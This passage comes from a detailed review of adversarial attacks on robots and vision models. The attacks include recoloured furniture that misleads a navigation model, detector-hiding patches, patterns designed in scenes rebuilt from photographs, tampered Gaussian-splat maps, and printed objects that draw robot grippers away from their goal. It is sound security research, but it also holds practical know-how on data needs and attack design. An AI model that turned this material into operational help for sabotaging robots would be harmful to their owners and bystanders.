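where π is the probability that HAMT gives to the attacker's next move and I is the set of directions. The sum covers every move on the attacker's route, including the stop. "Route so far" includes the moves that brought the robot to the furniture as well as the attacker's moves up to that point. A lower L means that the whole route is more probable.

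In this made-up example, the attacker wants a robot that is passing a sofa to enter the hall, go into the bedroom and stop:

| | Hall | Bedroom | Stop | L | Probability of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sofa | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 3.91 | 0.02 |
| Colours that help only the first move | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| Colours that help every move | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.42 |

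The software picks the last row, although the first move there is less probable than in the row above. In practice the last sofa's chance of success would be higher than 0.42, because HAMT always takes its most probable move and each of the attacker's moves has a probability above one half. With the middle sofa, the robot might enter the bedroom but then leave if another move scored above 0.40.

To change the colours, the software renders the panorama at the attack viewpoint and at the next two viewpoints on the attacker's route, runs HAMT, and works backwards from L to the furniture's texture. It uses only three viewpoints because more would have taken too much memory. Each colour channel can change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 levels out of 255. That is more than twice the limit of 32 in the main AdvOF tests, so people would probably notice the result. Each R2R attack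 took about 40 minutes on one data-centre graphics processor, so computing power is a minor obstacle compared with the scan. If the attack only has to stop the robot, the attacker's route has no moves and L contains just the stop command.

### Results with new directions

The main test had 273 cases, involving 68 chairs, cabinets, tables, plants, sofas and televisions in 39 buildings. Each object had to fill at least 40% of one of the 36 pictures that make up a panorama. Where several objects qualified, the researchers took the one that filled the most. This selection favours the attack, but a real attacker would also pick something large. The destination was always at least three metres from the user's goal.

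The test directions were not used to train HAMT or develop the attack, and the robot reached the furniture by a route not among the attacker's examples. But HAMT had trained in the same buildings, so the results do not show whether the attack works in buildings where the robot has not trained.

| On new R2R directions | Original furniture | Recoloured furniture |
|---|---|---|
| Stops immediately, when the attacker wants a stop | 0.98% | 75.98% |
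| Ends at the attacker's destination | 3.66% | 21.61% |
| Ends at the user's goal, during the route attack | 82.42% | 53.85% |

Stopping the robot was much easier than leading it somewhere, because leading it requires controlling several decisions in a row rather than one. If an attack had an independent 70% chance of working at each of four decisions, the robot would follow the whole route in only 24% of trips.

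The percentages for the route attack correspond to 59 arrivals at the attacker's destination, compared with 10 before, and 147 arrivals at the user's goal, compared with 225. Recolouring the furniture therefore reduced successful trips by 78 but gave the attacker only 49 extra arrivals. Many of the other robots got lost. The attack would work fairly well for someone who wants a delivery robot to fail, but someone who wants the parcel usually wouldn't get it. Including robots that then carried on, 38.46% reached the attacker's destination at some point, compared with 11.36% with the original colours. This higher figure is the relevant one if the attacker only wants the robot to pass a certain door.

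The test also favored the attacker because Yang and colleagues moved HAMT along the correct route to the attack viewpoint before letting it choose its own moves. A real robot has to reach the furniture by itself. If 80% of robots did so, the arrival rate of 21.61% would fall to about 17%.

Even with the directions used to compute the colours, the robot ended at the attacker's destination in only 30.26% of trips, so new wording does not seem to be the main reason for the failures. On a smaller set of cases, doubling the number of optimisation rounds raised the arrival rate with new directions from 19.05% to 26.53%, but tripling the number brought no further gain.

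The researchers repeated the experiment on RxR, a larger collection with longer routes and directions that average 78 words. The stopping attack was much weaker there, raising the stop rate only from 14.17% to 25.20%. They attribute this to HAMT's training on RxR, which teaches it to make long trips. An average RxR trip takes about 10.5 steps, compared with 6.1 in R2R, and the attack required HAMT to stop after four to six.

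The route attack on RxR supports this explanation. With the recoloured furniture, 78.74% of robots reached the attacker's destination at some point, up from 35.43%, but only 20.47% ended their trip there. The colours were apparently better at steering robots to the destination than at making them stop there. An attacker who wants to stop such a robot would probably do better to recolour furniture near the end of its usual trips. The RxR cases involve only 20 objects in nine buildings, though, so a few favourable rooms could have strongly affected the results.

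### Which data made a difference

Yang and colleagues varied parts of the method on 147 of the R2R cases. The table gives the share of trips with new directions that ended at the attacker's destination:

| What they varied | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoints rendered (1, 2 or 3) | 4.08% | 12.25% | 19.05% |
| Sets of directions per route (1, 2 or 3) | 12.93% | 17.69% | 19.05% |
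| Colour limit (0.1, 0.3 or 0.5) | 16.33% | 19.05% | 22.45% |

The number of viewpoints had the largest effect. When the attack used only one viewpoint, the robot reached the attacker's destination about as rarely as it did with unaltered furniture in the full test. A visitor who photographed the sofa from a single position would therefore gain almost nothing. The attacker also needs to know how the sofa looks from the next places on the chosen route.

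The researchers always had the full scan and limited the number of rendered viewpoints to save memory, so the experiment does not quite test how much data an attacker must collect. The method appears to need a detailed 3D model only around the three rendered viewpoints, with ordinary panoramas for the rest of each route. If so, an attacker might manage with a scan of one or two rooms, but the researchers did not test a partial scan.

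Adding a second set of directions for each route made the attack succeed in seven more of the 147 cases. A third set added only two more, which could easily be chance. Lowering the colour limit from 0.3 to 0.1 reduced the number of successes by only four, so an attacker could make the furniture considerably less conspicuous and still succeed almost as often.

The researchers also looked for features of the full R2R test that predicted success, using a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the robot followed the attacker's route. Recolouring the furniture raised the average score from 30.60 to 46.65. The score rose by a further 1.50 points for each extra percentage point of the picture that the object filled, averaged over the attacker's route. An object that filled ten percentage points more of the picture would therefore add about 15 points, nearly as much as the attack's average effect. Sofas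 and tables were especially effective, which the researchers suspect is partly due to their size.

The score rose when the examples showed the robot approaching from a wider variety of directions, but the evidence for this was weaker, as the overall test for this factor fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.081). Whether the user's directions mentioned the furniture made no detectable difference. The attacker therefore has to know that the robot will pass the sofa, but does not need the user's directions to mention it.

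### Rendered rooms, photographs and paint

R2R normally uses photographs as the program's visual input. Anderson and colleagues preferred them to images rendered from the 3D mesh because the mesh has gaps, particularly at windows and mirrors. But a photograph can't show how the room would look with a different sofa, so Yang and colleagues had to render every image. They also simplified the mesh and reduced the resolution of its texture to save computing power.

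Even without an attack, these cruder pictures lowered HAMT's success rate on R2R from 75.61% with photographs to 69.64% with rendered pictures. The researchers compared original and recoloured furniture in the same rendered rooms, so this drop does not explain the attack results. But they tested the colours only in rendered pictures, the kind for which the software computed them. They did not put the recoloured furniture into the original photographs or paint a real sofa, and they leave real-world use to future work. Their calculation does not average over lighting or errors in the paint, and real upholstery has folds and shadows that a simplified mesh lacks.

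An older attack gives some idea of what happens when the pictures change. *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first study of adversarial attacks on programs that move around a simulated building. The main program attacked had to explore a house and answer a question such as "What room is the chessboard located in?" The attack software picked the three recent views that it estimated contributed most to the program's answer, then recoloured every object visible in them, typically about five. The attacker therefore needed to be able to repaint much of a room, and needed access to the program's internals and recent views. For questions that started ten steps from the object, the program's accuracy fell from 50.23% to 6.17%. A version of the attack that aimed to stop the program early left it further from its target, especially on long trips.

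Liu and colleagues also loaded the recoloured houses into the simulator's original renderer, which they had not used to compute the colours. The attack still worked, but less well. They blamed image compression when the scenes were saved, small differences between the two renderers, and limits of the optimisation itself. A painted sofa differs from a rendered one much more than the two renderers differ from each other, so the HAMT attack would probably weaken more on real furniture.

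The 2020 attack still worked well with new questions about the same object and with new starting points. In a separate test, recolouring objects cut accuracy from 51.42% to 10.17% for the new questions and 8.19% for the new starting points. Any wrong answer counted as a success, whereas the later route attack on HAMT aimed to make the robot end in one particular place, so that attack's 21.61% looks far weaker but is not directly comparable. Liu and colleagues left 3D printing and projection onto real objects to future work.

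### A transparent patch on a television

Repainting or replacing a sofa is a lot of work for an attacker who wants to avoid attention. *Towards Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a patch that an attacker could print on a clear sheet and stick to an object. The robot had to find a television, which it recognised with a separate object detector, and the patch was meant to make the detector miss the television. The attacker knew the detector's internals and had a 3D model of the scene, but only needed to attach the patch to the television.

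The software placed virtual cameras in circles around the television and used the detector's confidence to select the most useful positions. It first computed the patch's colours over these views, then adjusted the transparency of each part to make the patch less noticeable. Across 121 test views, the detector missed the television in 19.01% without a patch, 29.75% with a random pattern and 98.35% with the finished patch.

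A patch computed from only one view still hid the television in 73.55% of the views, although one view had been almost useless for redirecting HAMT. This is probably because the patch has to suppress one kind of detection, while the sofa has to influence a series of different decisions. An attacker who only wants to hide an object may therefore need far less data about the place.

Hiding an object from most views may not stop a robot from finding it. For comparison, Chen and colleagues recoloured the whole television with a method adapted from the 2020 attack. The detector missed it in 85.12% of the views, but the robot still found it on every trip. With the patch, the robot's success rate fell from 100% to 60%. Like the cars that remember road signs, the robot needs to recognise the object only once. Over ten independent views, it would miss an object hidden in 85% of views about 20% of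 the time, and one hidden in 98% of views about 82% of the time.

The navigation result comes from a single scene. The simulator couldn't display transparent materials, so the patch was more visible in the simulator than intended. Chen and colleagues suggest that an ordinary laser printer could produce the patch, but they did not print one. Laser printers normally have no white toner, so colours printed on a clear sheet would probably look very dark over a black television screen.

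### Attackers without the program's weights

In their study of indoor lighting, Li and colleagues criticise both the furniture attack and the patch for requiring access to the program's internals. They compared their own method with a black-box attack that repaints walls. This attack used a genetic algorithm to try different wall textures, then keep and recombine the most harmful ones, judging by how the robot moved. It made 37.57% to 87.50% of otherwise successful trips fail, depending on the program and task.

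This shows that an attacker can compute harmful textures without the weights, but still needs data. The algorithm computed a new texture for every trip by running that trip repeatedly with different walls. An attacker would need a simulation of the building and a working copy of the program, or would have to repaint a real wall for each attempt. They would also have to know the robot's task in advance. For the program and task with the highest figure, setting the lights to a random brightness was enough to ruin 75% of trips, which makes that figure less impressive.

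HAMT is also several years old, and newer programs may react differently to altered furniture. *AdvNav* provides some indirect evidence, although it changes the robot's camera images and not the room. It also tested MapGPT, which asks a general vision-language model to choose each move. When a black mask covered part of every image, HAMT failed on 38.74% of the trips it had previously completed, while MapGPT failed on 17.78% or 27.40%, depending on the underlying model. Noise across the whole image harmed MapGPT much more than HAMT. A recoloured sofa, like the mask, changes only part of what the robot sees, so it might affect MapGPT less than HAMT.

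Newer programs may also depend less on earlier images. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) reports that success rates fell only slightly when researchers blurred up to about half of the early images in several programs' memories. If that is typical, a repainted sofa would have much less influence once the robot had moved on. But a program that works well with blurred images could still be misled by a computed pattern, which adds a false cue instead of only removing information.

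## Designing the altered object in a scene rebuilt from photographs

The furniture attack on HAMT started from a professional scan of a whole building, and AdvOF needed depth readings. Most attackers would have neither, but many could film a room with a phone. Software can turn the footage into a 3D scene, which an attacker can use to compute a surface pattern. The main test of this approach used a driving program, first in a simulator and then on a small radio-controlled car. The results suggest that a scene rebuilt from photographs can be accurate enough for designing the pattern, and that displaying the pattern in a real room is harder.

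### Radiance fields and Gaussian splats

Both common methods for rebuilding a scene start with photographs of the same place taken from many positions. Software matches details across the photographs to work out where the camera was for each one, so the attacker doesn't need a depth camera. It then adjusts a 3D model until pictures rendered from those positions look like the photographs.

A neural radiance field (NeRF) stores the scene as a function. For any point in space and any viewing direction, the function returns a colour and a density, which is near zero in empty air and high inside a solid object. To colour one pixel, the software follows a ray from the camera through that pixel, samples points along it and computes

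C = Σ Tₖ αₖ cₖ

where cₖ is the colour at sample k, αₖ is its opacity, which depends on the density, and Tₖ is the share of light that passes all the samples in front of it. Suppose that a ray crosses some haze with opacity 0.1 and then meets a red surface with opacity 0.9. The haze supplies 10% of the pixel's colour, the red surface 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and whatever lies behind it the remaining 9%. The formula also shows how a change to any stored colour would change the pixel. An attacker who builds a radiance field therefore gets differentiable rendering along with the scene.

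Gaussian splatting replaces the function with a very large number of soft, partly transparent ellipsoids called splats. Each has a position, size, orientation, opacity and colour. The software projects every splat onto the image as a blurred oval and blends the ovals from front to back, much as in the formula above. This is usually faster because the software doesn't have to evaluate a function at many points along every ray.

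A splat's colour normally depends on the viewing direction. This lets the model reproduce a reflection that slides across a car's bonnet as the viewer walks past, but it also lets a splat show a combination of colours from different directions that no painted surface could.

### A road junction rebuilt from 1,800 images

In *Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering*, Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues attacked a program that turns camera images directly into steering commands. They had trained the program themselves and used its internals, so the attack was white-box. Their first tests were in CARLA, a driving simulator that cannot calculate how changing an object's colours would change the images it renders. They therefore built a radiance field of a three-way junction from 1,800 CARLA images and their camera positions. They added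 two small cars and three fire hydrants, also as radiance fields, and searched for colours for these objects that would make the program steer its car as far as possible from the middle of the road.

The software maximises Σ d(xₜ), where xₜ is the car's position and heading at time t and d is its distance from the intended path. Three equations connect one moment with the next:

- oₜ = h(xₜ, θ), the image that the camera records, given the object colours θ
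- uₜ = π(oₜ), the steering command that the program chooses
- xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ), the car's next position and heading

A steering error changes the car's position, and so what its camera records next. The colours have to work over the whole drive, including when the car is already off course.

Storing every intermediate result of such a calculation would take too much memory, a problem that limited the HAMT attack to three viewpoints. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues simulated the drive once and then worked backwards through it, carrying only three numbers from each moment to the one before. These numbers describe how a small change in the car's position or heading would affect the rest of the drive. A longer drive therefore takes more time to compute but hardly any more memory.

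The researchers then put the recoloured objects into the original simulator without further changes. The table gives the total distance from the path over each drive, averaged over five attacks. The random colours are the best of 50 attempts in the rebuilt scene.

| Drive | Original scene, no attack | Rebuilt scene, computed colours | Original scene, computed colours | Original scene, random colours |
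|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 1,166 | 2,347 | 1,702 | 1,193 |
| Right turn | 1,315 | 4,105 | 2,101 | 1,476 |
| Left turn | 1,448 | 4,125 | 2,240 | 1,158 |

In the original scene, the computed colours increased the error by 46% to 60%, but only 28% to 45% of the extra error they caused in the rebuilt scene carried over. The researchers attribute the loss to visual imperfections in the rebuilt scene.

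Another of their experiments suggests that this is only part of the explanation. They rendered the objects as ordinary meshes directly on top of CARLA's own images, so the calculation involved no rebuilt background. The errors were 1,647, 1,727 and 3,397. Only the left turn had a larger error than with colours computed in the rebuilt scene. The comparison is rough because the two experiments drew the objects differently, but the rebuilt background may have done little to weaken the attack on the other two drives.

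Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues state that their attacks transfer if the rebuilt scene is "sufficiently close" to the original. They give no numerical threshold and did not repeat the attack with fewer images or a poorer reconstruction. Their 1,800 images were enough for this junction, but an attacker might manage with 200.

The driving program was also trained on the rebuilt scene, which supplied 60,000 of its 180,000 training images. The researchers added these images so that the program would not fail just because the rebuilt scene looked slightly odd. This makes it more likely that the computed colours caused the errors. But the training may also have helped the attack transfer, by making the program behave more similarly in the rebuilt scene and the original. A real attacker could not expect a robot's owner to train it on images from the attacker's reconstruction.

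Choosing where to put an object can help an attacker, though not on every route. In a further test, the software chose the objects' positions as well as their colours, using a program that the researchers had retrained on the earlier attacks. On the right turn, the error in the original scene rose from 1,648 to 2,707, compared with 1,981 for a random search. On the left turn it reached 1,808, compared with 1,792 for the random search. Neither method had any effect on the straight route.

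### The radio-controlled car

For the real-world test, the researchers marked a square track on the floor of a room with green tape. They filmed the room with an iPhone, first while walking around and then with the phone attached to the car, and built the radiance field from 2,161 images. The phone replaced the expensive equipment, but the researchers used almost exactly as many images for this one room as Matterport3D has colour images for an average building. If the software took two frames per second from the video, the filming lasted about 18 minutes. An outsider could perhaps walk around a room for that long, but would find it harder to attach a phone to the robot.

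The attack object was a cube at one corner of the track, where the car's camera would see it during the turn. The computed colours were sometimes very sensitive to the car's exact position, so the researchers optimised them over several slightly different starting positions, a limited form of expectation over transformation.

The researchers tested the cube without printing or painting it. In the first version of the test, a motion-capture system tracked the car and a green target, and a computer drew the pattern over the target in each camera image before the driving program received the image. The car physically moved, but the object existed only in its camera feed. In the second version, a 27-inch monitor at the corner displayed the pattern, and the car's camera filmed it. The researchers chose a monitor to simplify the lighting.

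Without a pattern, the car's total deviation from the track was 48. The computed patterns raised it to 157 in the rebuilt room, to 248 when the computer drew them into the camera feed, and to 76 when a monitor displayed them. Random patterns left it at 46 or 47 in the two real tests.

Overlaying the pattern on the camera feed had an even stronger effect than predicted from the rebuilt room, so the reconstruction was good enough for this attack. But showing the pattern on a monitor caused only 28 points of extra deviation, 86% less than the overlay's 200. The researchers suspect that the screen changed the pattern's appearance. The monitor results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 48, and the car left the track only occasionally. A painted cube would avoid problems specific to screens, but its colours would depend on the light in the room.

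This test also had the advantage that more than half of the driving program's training images, 12,000 of 21,584, came from the rebuilt room.

### Rebuilding the object instead of the place

An attacker who will accept any failure may not need a copy of the place. In *Adv3D*, Li, Lian and Chen (2023) made a radiance field of a car and pasted it at random positions into recorded street scenes. They searched for a texture that would, on average, make a detector miss all the vehicles around it, then tested it in 150 scenes not used in the search. One detector's mean average precision fell from 0.307 to 0.132. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and drops when a detector misses objects or reports false ones.

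The computed texture accounted for about 58% of that fall. The rest came from adding the car itself. A pasted car in ordinary colours lowered the score to 0.234, because it hid other vehicles and the scoring counted it as a false detection. Li and colleagues knew the detector's internals, and their only real-world trial appears in a supplementary video. They warn that the lighting on their car did not match that in the scenes, which could weaken a physical version of the attack.

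Other attackers rebuild only the object they want to alter. In *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) introduced TT3D, one of the older attacks in the AdvOF comparison. TT3D builds a radiance field of one object from "few multi-view images" (they don't specify how many), converts it into a mesh, and computes a texture and small shape changes that give the object a wrong label chosen by the attacker. Their objects came from a research collection, and they don't describe photographing real ones, so their test may not include the blur and uneven light of a phone recording.

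TT3D changes the internal values from which the radiance field calculates surface colours, rather than changing the colour of each point separately. Each value affects many points, so the result is a broad pattern rather than fine noise. This made the objects much better at fooling classifiers they weren't designed for. When Huang and colleagues changed the point colours directly, the objects fooled the classifier they were designed for in 99.90% of rendered images, but no more than 8.73% on any of ten other classifiers. With TT3D, the rate was 88.98% on the classifier the objects were designed for and between 51.54% and 89.14% on the others.

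They then made 20 of the objects on a full-colour 3D printer, ten designed to fool each of two classifiers. They circled each object with a phone for about 20 seconds, against three different backgrounds, and took 200 frames from each recording. The classifier that an object was designed to fool gave the chosen wrong label in 76.45% to 91.55% of frames, depending on the background and the classifier. The turtle that Athalye and colleagues printed from a finished 3D model had a similar rate of 82%, so rebuilding the object from images seems to have lowered the success rate little, if at all. On classifiers that the attackers had not used, the rates ranged from 21.20% to 90.40%. Even the lowest is well above chance, since the classifiers choose among 1,000 labels. Neither these tests nor those on the turtle involved a robot.

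### A toy car under different lights

Lou, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation*, used splats to design patterns that hide vehicles from detectors. They say the method can rebuild a vehicle and its surroundings from "only a few images". Splats also caused a problem because their colour can change with the viewing direction. The software could design a pattern that gave the same part of a door one colour from the left and another from the right, which no sticker can do. Some splats also lay slightly off the car's surface and hid one another from certain angles.

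Their follow-up method, *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), removes the cause of the first problem by storing each splat's own colour separately from its roughness, metallic shine and the light that falls on it. The software can then show the same car at noon or dusk, and the attack changes only each splat's own colour, which is the same from every side. A separate image model redraws the background to match the new light.

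R-PGA also departs from the simple average used in expectation over transformation. An average can look good even if the pattern fails badly from a few angles. R-PGA therefore keeps a difficulty score for each combination of viewpoint, distance and lighting, and optimises the pattern more often on the difficult ones. The chance of choosing a combination with score s is proportional to eˢ. With only two combinations, scored 2 and 0, it would choose the harder one 88% of the time.

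For the physical test, the researchers printed the pattern as stickers and put them on a 1:24-scale toy Audi. They photographed it about 1,200 times, from all sides and two heights, in strong, normal and low light. The camera was 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to 4.8 to 12 metres from a full-size car. The average precision of YOLO-V3, the detector they had computed the pattern for, fell from 0.9131 to 0.2840. The pattern worked best in normal light, where average precision was 0.1849, and worst in low light, where it was 0.3637.

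This is good evidence that a printed pattern can keep working when the light changes, but weaker evidence for the value of photographs. ACTIVE, an older method that uses a ready-made mesh and a simulator, reached 0.3283 on the same toy car, so R-PGA's lead was fairly small. Lou and colleagues used simulator images for their digital tests, and they don't state whether the printed pattern came from photographs of the toy or how many images they used.

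The pattern was much less effective against newer detectors. In simulation, DINO's score fell only from 0.8993 to 0.7421, and GLIP's from 0.9387 to 0.6749. An attacker who designs a pattern on an old public detector would probably fail to hide a car from a robot that uses either one.

### When the robot's own map is a splat

Robotics researchers have begun to use Gaussian splats for navigation and grasping, so a splat model can also be the robot's own map. If the robot's detector examines pictures rendered from that map, someone who alters the map can mislead the robot without touching anything in the real place. Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, describe two such attacks, CLOAK and DAGGER. Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ComplicitSplat*, add a third. The attacks require different kinds of access:

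| Attack | What the attacker must control | Knowledge of the detector | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOAK | Images used to build the splat | None | Detector missed a car in 78 of 80 overhead views |
| DAGGER | Finished splat file | Full | Detector labelled a car "person" with over 70% confidence |
| ComplicitSplat | Finished splat file | None | Detectors failed in 40% to 65% of views, depending on the disguise |

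CLOAK uses the fact that a splat's colour can change with viewing direction, which had caused trouble for the sticker designers. Of the 210 images used to build the splat, 110 showed a normal car, 80 showed it from above with a road texture, and 20 showed it from behind with a stop-sign texture. The finished splat reproduced all three appearances. A person inspecting the car in the map from ground level would see nothing unusual, but the car blended into the road when viewed from above.

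The 78 missed views probably overstate the effect, because the detector, YOLOv8, is weak from overhead. In the ComplicitSplat experiments, its average precision was only 0.31 on an unaltered car seen from above. CLOAK did not test an unaltered car from the same 80 positions.

ComplicitSplat corrects for this by counting only views in which the detector recognised the original object. The attacker downloads a splat file, renders pictures from the chosen directions and has an image generator edit about 25 of them, for example to make a car look like grass. The software then continues to train the splat so as to minimise

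α · (error on edited views) + β · (error on ordinary views)

where α is between 10 and 25 and β is 1. The second term keeps the object normal from every other direction. When the researchers removed it, the disguise spread beyond the chosen angles. The whole process takes about 36 minutes on one data-centre graphics processor.

Across six detectors, disguising a car as grass worked in 65.42% of views and disguising it as road in 50.69%. A stop sign with a clock on it fooled the detectors in 58.56% of views, and one with a football in 40.31%. Two defences designed for splats did little to restore detection.

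Hull and colleagues call ComplicitSplat a black-box attack, which is accurate for the detector but not for the map, which the attacker can rewrite completely. The attacker must also get the altered file to the victim. This is plausible for splats on public sharing sites, which developers may download to train or test a robot. To alter the map of someone's home, the attacker would have to break into the robot or its online storage. CLOAK needs control over the images before the robot builds the map. In principle, an attacker could get this control physically by covering a car while a drone maps it from above and uncovering it for the ground-level pictures, but the CLOAK experiments did not test this.

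All three attacks are therefore attacks on data, and ordinary paint could not reproduce their full effect. Matt paint has roughly the same colour from every side, apart from changes in brightness. A splat typically stores nine numbers for each of red, green and blue to describe how that colour varies with viewing direction, so the same spot on a flat stop sign can be red from the front and white from the left. A lenticular print, the ridged plastic used for postcards that change when tilted, could do something similar, but it shows only a few pictures and would look odd on a road sign.

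The grass-coloured car is a partial exception. When Hull and colleagues stopped the splats' colours from changing with viewing direction, the disguise still worked nearly as well from above. Someone could simply paint a car's roof to look like grass, and people on the ground would not see most of it. The researchers tested only digital scenes and left printed versions to future work.

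## Printed objects with computed surface patterns against robot arms

Two groups of researchers computed surface patterns in a simulator, made solid objects with those patterns and tested them on real robot arms. *Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, March 2026) describes an object that draws a robot's gripper towards it and away from the robot's real goal. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, April 2026) puts the pattern on the object that the robot has to pick up. Both groups changed only the colours of the objects, not the shapes. The robots had no map, so the patterns directly affected their movements.

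Lee and colleagues' attacker only has to leave an object near the robot, and could hide it in a shipment that a warehouse robot will unpack. The Tex3D attacker needs physical access to the object the robot is about to handle, to repaint or replace it.

### An object that attracts the gripper

Lee and colleagues ran a white-box attack on a small neural network that turns images from the robot's wrist camera into movements. The network had learned by trial and error, in a simulator, to move a gripper to a can of tomato soup. It takes no written instructions and doesn't have to grasp the can. The patterned object was a mustard bottle in the same scene.

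A wrist camera makes this harder because it moves with the gripper. If a pattern merely pushes the arm aside, the camera may turn away from the bottle, and the robot then sees the can again and recovers. Lee and colleagues therefore looked for a pattern that makes the gripper turn towards the bottle and approach it, which also keeps the bottle in view. The main quantity that their software minimises is the pose loss:

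L = (1 − cos θ) + 0.1 · d

Here d is how far the gripper would be from the bottle after the next movement, and θ is the angle between the direction the gripper would then point and the direction of the bottle.

If a movement would leave the gripper 0.40 metres from the bottle and pointing 60° away from it, L is 0.50 for the angle plus 0.04 for the distance, or 0.54, assuming the software measures distance in metres. A movement that ends at the same distance but only 20° off gives 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10. Moving ten centimetres closer without turning would lower L by only 0.01, so the pattern has to turn the gripper before anything else.

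The software also estimates which parts of the image most influence the robot's movement. A second term rewards influence from the bottle and penalises influence from the can. Removing this term only slightly reduced the share of trials in which the gripper went to the bottle, from 80.36% to 78.08%.

Computing the pattern to draw the gripper to the bottle made far more difference. When the researchers computed a pattern only to disturb the movement and reduce the can's influence, the gripper missed the can in 15.20% of trials and went to the bottle in 0.04%, or one trial in 2,500. This control also shows that strange colouring alone doesn't attract the gripper to the bottle.

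### Drawing one object into a simulator's image

Like CARLA, the simulator has no differentiable renderer. Instead of rebuilding the whole scene as a radiance field, Lee and colleagues used composite rendering, in which a differentiable renderer draws only the bottle and the simulator draws everything else. The software combines the two pictures:

I = (1 − M) · I(simulator) + M · I(differentiable)

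M is 1 for pixels that show the bottle and 0 for all others. The policy receives the combined picture, and the software works backwards from L, through the bottle's pixels, to the texture. The attacker can't alter the table or the can, so the software doesn't need to calculate the effect of changing their colours.

In each of 10,000 rounds, the policy made ten movements in each of four simulated scenes, with the current version of the texture on the bottle. The software therefore also used camera views recorded after the arm had begun to go wrong. The calculation took about five hours on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. For the tests, Lee and colleagues rendered the finished texture with the simulator's standard renderer alone, so their success rates include any loss from changing renderers.

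### From far to near

The gripper started 25 to 80 centimetres from the bottle. The camera captures only broad areas of colour from far away, but fine detail from close up, so a texture optimised for every distance at once has to meet conflicting requirements. Lee and colleagues therefore optimised the texture in five stages, drawing the starting distances at random but favouring shorter ones in each new stage. If their distributions cover the whole range, the average starting distances were about 72, 63, 53, 42 and 33 centimetres.

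| Order of optimisation | Gripper went to the bottle | Gripper missed the can |
|---|---|---|
| Far to near | 80.36% | 81.76% |
| All distances together | 73.72% | 75.44% |
| Near to far | 67.04% | 69.36% |

Working from near to far did worst because later work on distant views blurred the fine detail. Whichever order was used, nearly all the robots that missed the can went to the bottle, so the attacker had much more control than with the recoloured sofa. But this task is easier to hijack, since the robot only has to approach one visible object instead of another.

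The far-to-near texture worked in 61.60% of trials that started 25 to 36 centimetres from the bottle and in 97.40% of those that started 69 to 80 centimetres away. Each movement differed less from the normal one at long range, so small errors probably added up over the longer approach.

It also drew the gripper to the bottle in 56.68% to 71.20% of trials on three policies with other visual encoders, compared with 79.08% for the original policy in the same test. An attacker without access to the robot's policy could therefore train a substitute for the same task and still succeed fairly often.

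### A flat patch seen from the side

Lee and colleagues compared their object with a flat patch, a thin slab whose top they optimised in the same simulator by the same method. The table shows how often the gripper went to each. At 0°, the camera looks straight at the patch.

| Viewing angle | Flat patch | Patterned object |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 73.00% | 78.00% |
| 20–30° | 54.80% | 62.00% |
| 40–50° | 31.00% | 60.00% |
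| 60–70° | 15.00% | 40.00% |
| 70–90° | 10.60% | 34.20% |
| Average of all eight ranges | 39.90% | 57.90% |

The viewing angle probably explains most of this difference. A small square seen from 65° off straight-on fills 42% (cos 65°) of the image area it would fill from directly in front at the same distance, and at 80° it fills 17%. An upright object always turns some of its surface towards the camera. So the comparison doesn't show that a computed pattern is inherently stronger on a solid object. Someone attacking a robot that always looks down from above would gain only about five percentage points by making an object instead of printing a sheet.

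### A cube and a cylinder in front of a real robot

For the physical test, Lee and colleagues made a patterned cube and a patterned cylinder. They put a camera on the wrist of a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. They computed the patterns in simulation under varied lighting, to prepare them for real rooms. The robot had to reach the soup can in one setting and a cube-shaped object in the other. Each figure for the real robot comes from 30 trials, with five starting positions of the gripper and six positions of the patterned object. A trial counted as a reach if the gripper came within ten centimetres.

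| Robot's goal | Patterned object | Went to it in simulation | Went to it in reality | Missed the goal in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup can | Cube | 71.60% | 60.00% | 73.33% |
| Soup can | Cylinder | 76.20% | 73.33% | 76.67% |
| Cube-shaped object | Cube | 72.80% | 50.00% | 60.00% |
| Cube-shaped object | Cylinder | 75.40% | 53.33% | 63.33% |

This is better physical evidence than any of the earlier experiments provide. Here a robot repeatedly moved to the wrong place because of a solid object in front of it. The tests of the printed turtle and the toy Audi used no robot, and the test of the radio-controlled car showed the pattern on a monitor.

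However, with only 15 successes in 30 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 67%. Lee and colleagues also don't report how often the real robot missed its goal without a pattern, so some of the misses may be ordinary mistakes. That explanation is less likely for the trials that ended at the patterned object, because this rarely happened in simulation when the pattern wasn't designed to attract the gripper.

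Changing the light weakened the attack. Under steady dim or bright light, the gripper went to the patterned object in 46.67% to 56.67% of trials. When a monitor cast changing light on the scene, the rate fell to 36.67% with the can as the goal and 33.33% with the cube-shaped object. Hiding 40% to 70% of the patterned object had a similar effect, with rates of 43.33% and 36.67% for the same two goals. Moving the object during the trial gave rates of 46.67% and 40.00%.

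Lee and colleagues attribute the gap between simulation and reality to lighting, shadows and print quality. Their cube and cylinder are also convenient shapes for an attacker, who could cover either with ordinary printed sheets because the surfaces unroll flat. A duck would be much harder to cover. They tested theirs only in simulation, where it attracted the gripper in 63.20% of trials.

### A pattern on the object to be picked up

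Chen and colleagues attacked larger models that also follow written instructions: OpenVLA, a public vision-language-action model; OpenVLA-OFT, a version trained differently; and π0 and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. They tested these models on LIBERO, a standard collection of simulated tasks such as picking up a bowl or putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. LIBERO has four groups of tasks, and the researchers ran each task 50 times.

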